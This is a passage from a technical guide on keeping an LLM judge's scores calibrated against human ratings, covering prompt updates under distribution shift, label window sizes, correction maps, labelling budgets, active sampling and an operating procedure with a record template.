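On streams without a deliberate shift, the best configuration for the GPT judge combined SIMBA with Rubric Synthesis and had an average error of about 0.48. For Gemma, a medium-sized SIMBA had an error of 0.50 and used about 18.7 million tokens, or 37,000 per turn. A larger version used 26.3 million tokens and was no more accurate. Only two configurations, both versions of Rubric Synthesis, offered a good trade-off between token use and error for both judges, so a team can't assume that the best method for one judge will suit another.

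The researchers then changed the distribution of human scores abruptly after turn 214. The table gives median errors for one type of stream, with the improvement over the original prompt in brackets.

| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after | After the next update | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 0.37 (58%) | 0.66 (−12%) | 0.69 (11%) | 0.52 (25%) |
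| GPT, GEPA then TPE | 0.41 (51%) | 0.49 (21%) | 0.51 (26%) | 0.51 (27%) |
| GPT, SIMBA then Rubric Synthesis | 0.37 (58%) | 0.61 (7%) | 0.58 (5%) | 0.46 (34%) |
| Gemma, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 0.34 (59%) | 1.04 (−11%) | 0.84 (16%) | 0.59 (39%) |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 0.35 (59%) | 0.58 (31%) | 0.52 (46%) | 0.47 (51%) |
| Gemma, TPE (large) | 0.56 (40%) | 0.53 (40%) | 0.57 (34%) | 0.54 (32%) |

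The prompts that best fitted the old stream often had the largest increases in error after the shift. Rubric Synthesis gave Gemma the lowest error before the shift and the highest just after it. Choosing examples with TPE gave a higher error at first, but that error changed much less.

An update can also increase the error. On another type of stream, medium Rubric Synthesis with the GPT judge had an error of 0.36 before the shift and 1.10 just after it. The next update raised the error to 1.33, more than twice the original prompt's error. Only the final update brought it down, to 0.44.

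The choice of labels probably contributed to this failure. At each update, the method learned from the turns since the last update and compared candidate prompts on the batch before those turns. At turn 265, it learned from turns 164 to 265, half of them from before the shift, and chose a prompt based on turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. A team that updates after a change should choose and test the new prompt on cases from after the change.

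### Did the error trigger help?

The researchers also tried updating whenever the average error over the latest 20 or 50 turns reached a threshold. They tested two methods with the GPT judge on the type of stream shown in the table above.

| When the prompt was updated | GEPA | Rubric Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Error of at least 0.4 over 20 turns | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Error of at least 0.6 over 20 turns | 0.50 | 0.53 |
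| Error of at least 0.4 over 50 turns | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Error of at least 0.6 over 50 turns | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Periodic schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The most sensitive trigger had the lowest error for both methods. The advantage for GEPA is uncertain because *PromptOps* gives GEPA's periodic error as 0.59 in this comparison but 0.55 elsewhere.

The result may also come more from frequent updates than from the trigger. The best settings had average errors of 0.47 and 0.49, both above the 0.4 threshold, so the trigger probably fired in many of the 20-turn windows. It could fire up to 25 times in 500 turns, while the periodic schedule made six updates. Kleinkop and colleagues did not test a periodic schedule with as many updates as the trigger, and they give no token counts for this comparison.

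Every turn in these experiments received a complete human rating immediately. A real team would get fewer labels, get them later, and sometimes disagree about them. The study covers only one benchmark, with three runs per condition, and it didn't compare prompt revision with refitting a calibration map, which would use no extra tokens. A team should try refitting the map first if the judge already ranks answers well.

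### How many weeks of labels to use

When a judge's error changes gradually, including older labels makes the estimate of that error less noisy but biases it towards past values. Suppose the team labels 50 answers a week, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the true average residual moves by 0.01 a week. The team estimates the current average as the mean of the residuals from the last $w$ weeks.

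The noise in this average has a variance of $0.25^2/(50w)$. The average describes the middle of the window, which is $(w-1)/2$ weeks old, so it lags behind by $0.01(w-1)/2$. Together these give

$$\text{root-mean-square error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25^2}{50w} + \left(\frac{0.01\,(w-1)}{2}\right)^2}.$$

| Weeks of labels | Error from noise | Error from lag | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
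| 3 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Three weeks is the best whole number here. Eight weeks of labels are worse than one, even though the team has paid for eight times as many. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, $m$ for the labels per week and $d$ for the weekly drift, the best window satisfies

$$w^2(w-1) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{m\,d^2}.$$

If the drift were only 0.002 a week, the best window would be about nine weeks. A team can estimate the drift by fitting a line to its weekly average residuals. With 50 labels a week for 12 weeks, the margin of error on the slope is about ±0.006 a week.

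If reviewers take two weeks to return labels, every window lags by a further 0.02. The best window is then two weeks, with an error of 0.035, which is no better than using a single week of labels without the delay.

After a sudden change, the team should estimate the level using only labels collected since the change. Suppose a new chatbot version moved the average residual by 0.10 a week ago. A three-week window would still include two weeks of older labels, so its estimate would miss about 0.07 of the change. The older labels may still be useful for estimating the map's shape if the error has moved by a similar amount at every score.

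### Which map to fit with few labels

The best method depends partly on the number of labels. Morandi compared two ways to correct a judge's scores, a straight line and a *neural flow*, which is a small neural network that can learn a curved relationship. The data were 1,700 chatbot answers, with GPT-4's scores as the reference. Morandi made an artificial judge by distorting those scores with a known curve, extra credit for some long answers, and random noise, then tested both corrections on 200 of the answers.

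| Correction | Labels | Error in the average | Average error per answer | Mismatch in the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Line | 100 | 0.035 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Line | 1,500 | 0.041 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.039 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

Errors are in points on a five-point scale, and the last column is a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. With 100 labels, both methods removed most of the error in the average. Adding 1,400 more didn't improve the linear fit, because a line can't follow a curve, and it improved the neural flow by only 0.02 points per answer.

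Morandi concludes that a line is better with about 100 labels and a flow with 1,000 or more, but the evidence for this crossover is weak. With 100 labels, the flow already had a lower error per answer, and the line did better only at matching the distributions. That comparison used one random split. Over 50 splits, the line's average mismatch with 100 labels was 0.060, about the same as the flow's single result of 0.058. Morandi also built the judge's distortion so that a line could not remove it. The line is still a sensible choice for small samples because it is simple and gave almost the same answer with 100 labels as with 1,500.

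Real judges show a similar plateau. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 corrections on five human-rated datasets. Using ten times as many labels to fit the single-pass methods reduced the average error per answer by only 4.3%. The paper's preferred method matches percentiles, so if 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 60% of human scores are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. This method cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, but two quite different methods reached 0.52 and 0.54.

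The task affected the results more than the correction method did, and no correction worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each task or criterion and refitting it whenever the judge changes. They also compared rules for deciding when to stop collecting labels. Stopping at a fixed 200 labels gave a median error 5 to 6% above the lowest error in each run, and stopping at 100 gave one about 9% above it. Both did better than five rules meant to detect when the error had levelled off.

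This plateau applies to errors on individual answers. More labels still make a level claim more precise, because random errors average out. With a residual standard deviation of 0.25, going from 100 to 1,000 test labels cuts the margin on the average residual from ±0.05 to ±0.015, even if the map doesn't improve.

For pass-or-fail judges, the balance of the labels matters too. If only 5 of 50 labelled answers are bad, the team has to estimate specificity from those five. Chen and colleagues warn that Rogan–Gladen intervals can then become very wide. Methods that estimate the expected human label for each verdict are more stable. If the team has 16 labels from a new task, they are better used to fit a single temperature than to test the old map.

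### Dividing the budget between judge calls and labels

More judge calls reduce the error from scoring only a sample of answers, and more labels reduce the error in the map. Landesberg and Narayan approximate the variance of a reported level as

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}}{m},$$

where $n$ is the number of judged answers and $m$ the number of labels. The two $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much variance each source contributes. If a judge call costs $c_S$ and a label $c_Y$, the budget is $c_S n + c_Y m$. At the best split, the last dollar spent on either reduces the variance by the same amount:

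$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{c_S n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}}{c_Y m^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}}.$$

In their Arena experiment, a judge call cost 0.064 times as much as a label from GPT-5. The map accounted for 90% of the variance with 1,000 judged answers and 50 labels, which implies a variance ratio of 0.45. The best share of answers to label is therefore $\sqrt{0.064 \times 0.45}$, or 17%, rather than the 5% they used. For the same money, the team could have judged about 490 answers and labelled 83 of them, which would have narrowed the margin of error by about 13%.

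A team can check its budget split without solving for $n$ and $m$, because at the best split the map's share of the variance equals the labels' share of the budget. In the Arena case, labels accounted for 44% of the budget but the map caused 90% of the variance, so more of the budget should have gone to labels.

Human labels cost much more than GPT-5's. Suppose a human label costs $2, a judge call costs $0.00156 as in Li's experiments, and the variance ratio is still 0.45. The best split of $400 is then about 190 human labels and 10,000 judge calls. The calls cost only about $16, so almost the whole budget goes to human labels.

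Under the rule, a team labels a larger share of the prompts when several systems use the same map, because every system benefits from a better map. With five systems, the Arena share rises from 17% to 38%. The formula covers only random error and assumes that the map is correct for every system, so a team should first set aside labels for transport tests and then apply the rule to the rest.

### Choosing which answers to label

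Labeling answers at random seems wasteful when the judge is confident about some and unsure about others. *Active sampling* labels uncertain answers more often and reweights the residuals to keep the estimate unbiased. In theory, the best probability of selecting an answer is proportional to the typical size of its residual.

Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 on half the answers and 0.4 on the other half. Labelling the second group four times as often as the first cuts the variance from the labels by 26% compared with uniform sampling. But if the team mixes up the groups and labels the first four times as often, the variance is 2.4 times as large as with uniform sampling.

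Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found little gain in practice from using the current item to decide whether to label it. They estimated averages for politeness scores, wine ratings, approval of politicians and a synthetic dataset. Rules that used the current item gave intervals about as wide as those from a simpler rule that soon settled on a constant labeling rate. The simpler rule's intervals were slightly narrower on two of the four datasets.

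Sfyraki and Wang's proof covers a narrower case, in which the labelling rule can learn from earlier items but can't use the current one. If the rule learns well enough to compete with the best constant rate, its labelling rate must converge to the highest rate the budget allows. Li cites this result as showing that uncertainty-driven sampling is no better than a fixed budget in the long run, but they proved less than that. A rule that uses the current answer can still help, as in the example above, if it predicts the judge's errors well.

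*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) suggests a check before adopting an active sampling rule. The check divides the variance of a plain average of uniformly sampled labels by the initial variance of the residual estimate under the proposed rule. A higher ratio suggests a larger gain from active sampling. Unless a team has evidence of a gain on its own past labels, it should sample uniformly, with extra labels for the groups it needs to report separately.

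### An operating procedure

1. State the claim, the cases it covers and the largest acceptable error. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and settings.
2. Label a random sample of current answers every week, with some old anchors hidden among them. Have the judge rescore the anchors at regular intervals.
3. Test the current map on the new labels before using them to refit anything.
4. At every known change, run a transport test before publishing a level.
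5. After a failed test or an alarm, use the anchors and fresh labels to narrow down the cause, then choose the cheapest response that addresses it.
6. Test any new map or prompt on labels that played no part in choosing or fitting it. Have a person approve the switch, and keep the old version for rollback.
7. Review every published claim that depended on the part that changed.

The team also needs a record that links each claim to its evidence. The sample record here continues the earlier example, in which the map had predicted that people would accept 70 of 100 new answers, but they accepted 58.

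| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, settings and handling of unreadable output | Dated version, temperature 0, failed calls retried once |
| Prompt | Full text, version and the labels used to revise it | Version 4, revised with labels from January |
| Map | Method, inputs, fitted values and any intercept correction | Isotonic, score only, fitted on 500 labels, shifted by −0.12 |
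| Labels | Dates, guidelines, chance of selection and purpose | 100 random answers, 3–7 March, guidelines version 2, for testing and the intercept |
| Tests | Average residual, interval, tolerance and results by group | −0.12, from −0.21 to −0.03, failed; too few labels to test Spanish |
| Claims supported | The figure and the cases it covers | 58% ± 9 points for this chatbot version in March |
| Claims not supported | Uses that the tests do not cover | Release decisions, Spanish answers, later versions |

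Landesberg and Narayan also store the judge's configuration with every score, count the cases they exclude, and record the reason for each exclusion. Those counts matter if the excluded cases differ from the rest, for instance because the judge's calls fail more often on long answers. If the company changes its review guidelines in June, the team can use the dates to find every figure that rests on older labels and decide which answers to relabel first.
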